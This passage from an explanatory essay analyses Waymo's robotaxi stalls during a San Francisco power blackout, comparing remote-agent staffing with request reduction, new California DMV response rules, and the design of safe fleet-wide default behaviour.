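Training cannot help an agent who gets more questions than they have time to answer. We can compare two remedies, adding agents and reducing the number of questions, using the blackout example with 800 affected cars.

| Change | Average time to get an answer | Cars in the blackout standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 minutes | about 410 |
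| A third more agents (93 instead of 70) | 3.7 minutes | about 215 |
| Affected cars ask half as often | 2.9 minutes | about 100 |
| Both | about 1 minute | about 40 |

Halving the rate of requests to human agents does more than hiring a third more agents, and it takes effect immediately. Extra agents have to be trained, awake and near a computer when the emergency begins. They can still be worth having for problems that software cannot remove, such as a damaged car or a call from a fire crew.

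Waymo's changes after the blackout mostly reduce or prioritize requests for human help. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an internal alert. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city officials in March 2026 that it had also given its hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency, but it declined to say when it would have more capacity. The alert may be the most valuable of these measures, because on December 20 the company had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in which it could have called in staff or taken cars off the road.

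Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. The longest call in the blackout lasted more than 50 minutes. Companies must also direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. They must report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet.

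A company could meet the 30-second target every ordinary day and still miss it in a disaster, so average response time is the wrong measure. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and for exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could also cut communications between the cars and their agents.

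### Safe behaviour without help

If help may not arrive in time, the system needs a safe default action that doesn't depend on it. For Flight 447, this would have been to keep the nose and thrust steady until the readings returned. For Knight, it would have been to stop trading. Such defaults are useful in the first minute because nobody has to understand the fault before using them.

A default that is safe for one machine can also be harmful when many use it at once. A single car that waits at a dark junction causes a short delay, but hundreds of waiting cars can block ambulances from a district. Designers have to ask what would happen if every machine in the fleet adopted the default at the same time, and how long the fleet could stay in that state. Some systems, such as the Patriot battery, have no clearly safe default.

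Letting the cars cross without asking also carries a risk, since a remote agent may occasionally catch a mistake. Suppose the check prevents one collision in every 100,000 crossings. Dropping it for all 7,000 crossings on December 20 would have added an average of 0.07 collisions, which seems an acceptable risk for keeping the streets open. If the check prevents one in every 1,000, dropping it would have added an average of seven collisions, and Waymo would have done better to take the cars off the road early. Waymo can estimate the rate from its records of how often an agent told a car not to cross.

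Waymo's power-cut setting keeps the check with agents at an isolated broken signal, when they have time to answer, and relaxes it when a whole area loses power. This is sensible as long as someone marks the area promptly and the cars judge the junctions well. A rehearsal with hundreds of simulated cars, at dusk and in heavy traffic, could test both conditions before another blackout.
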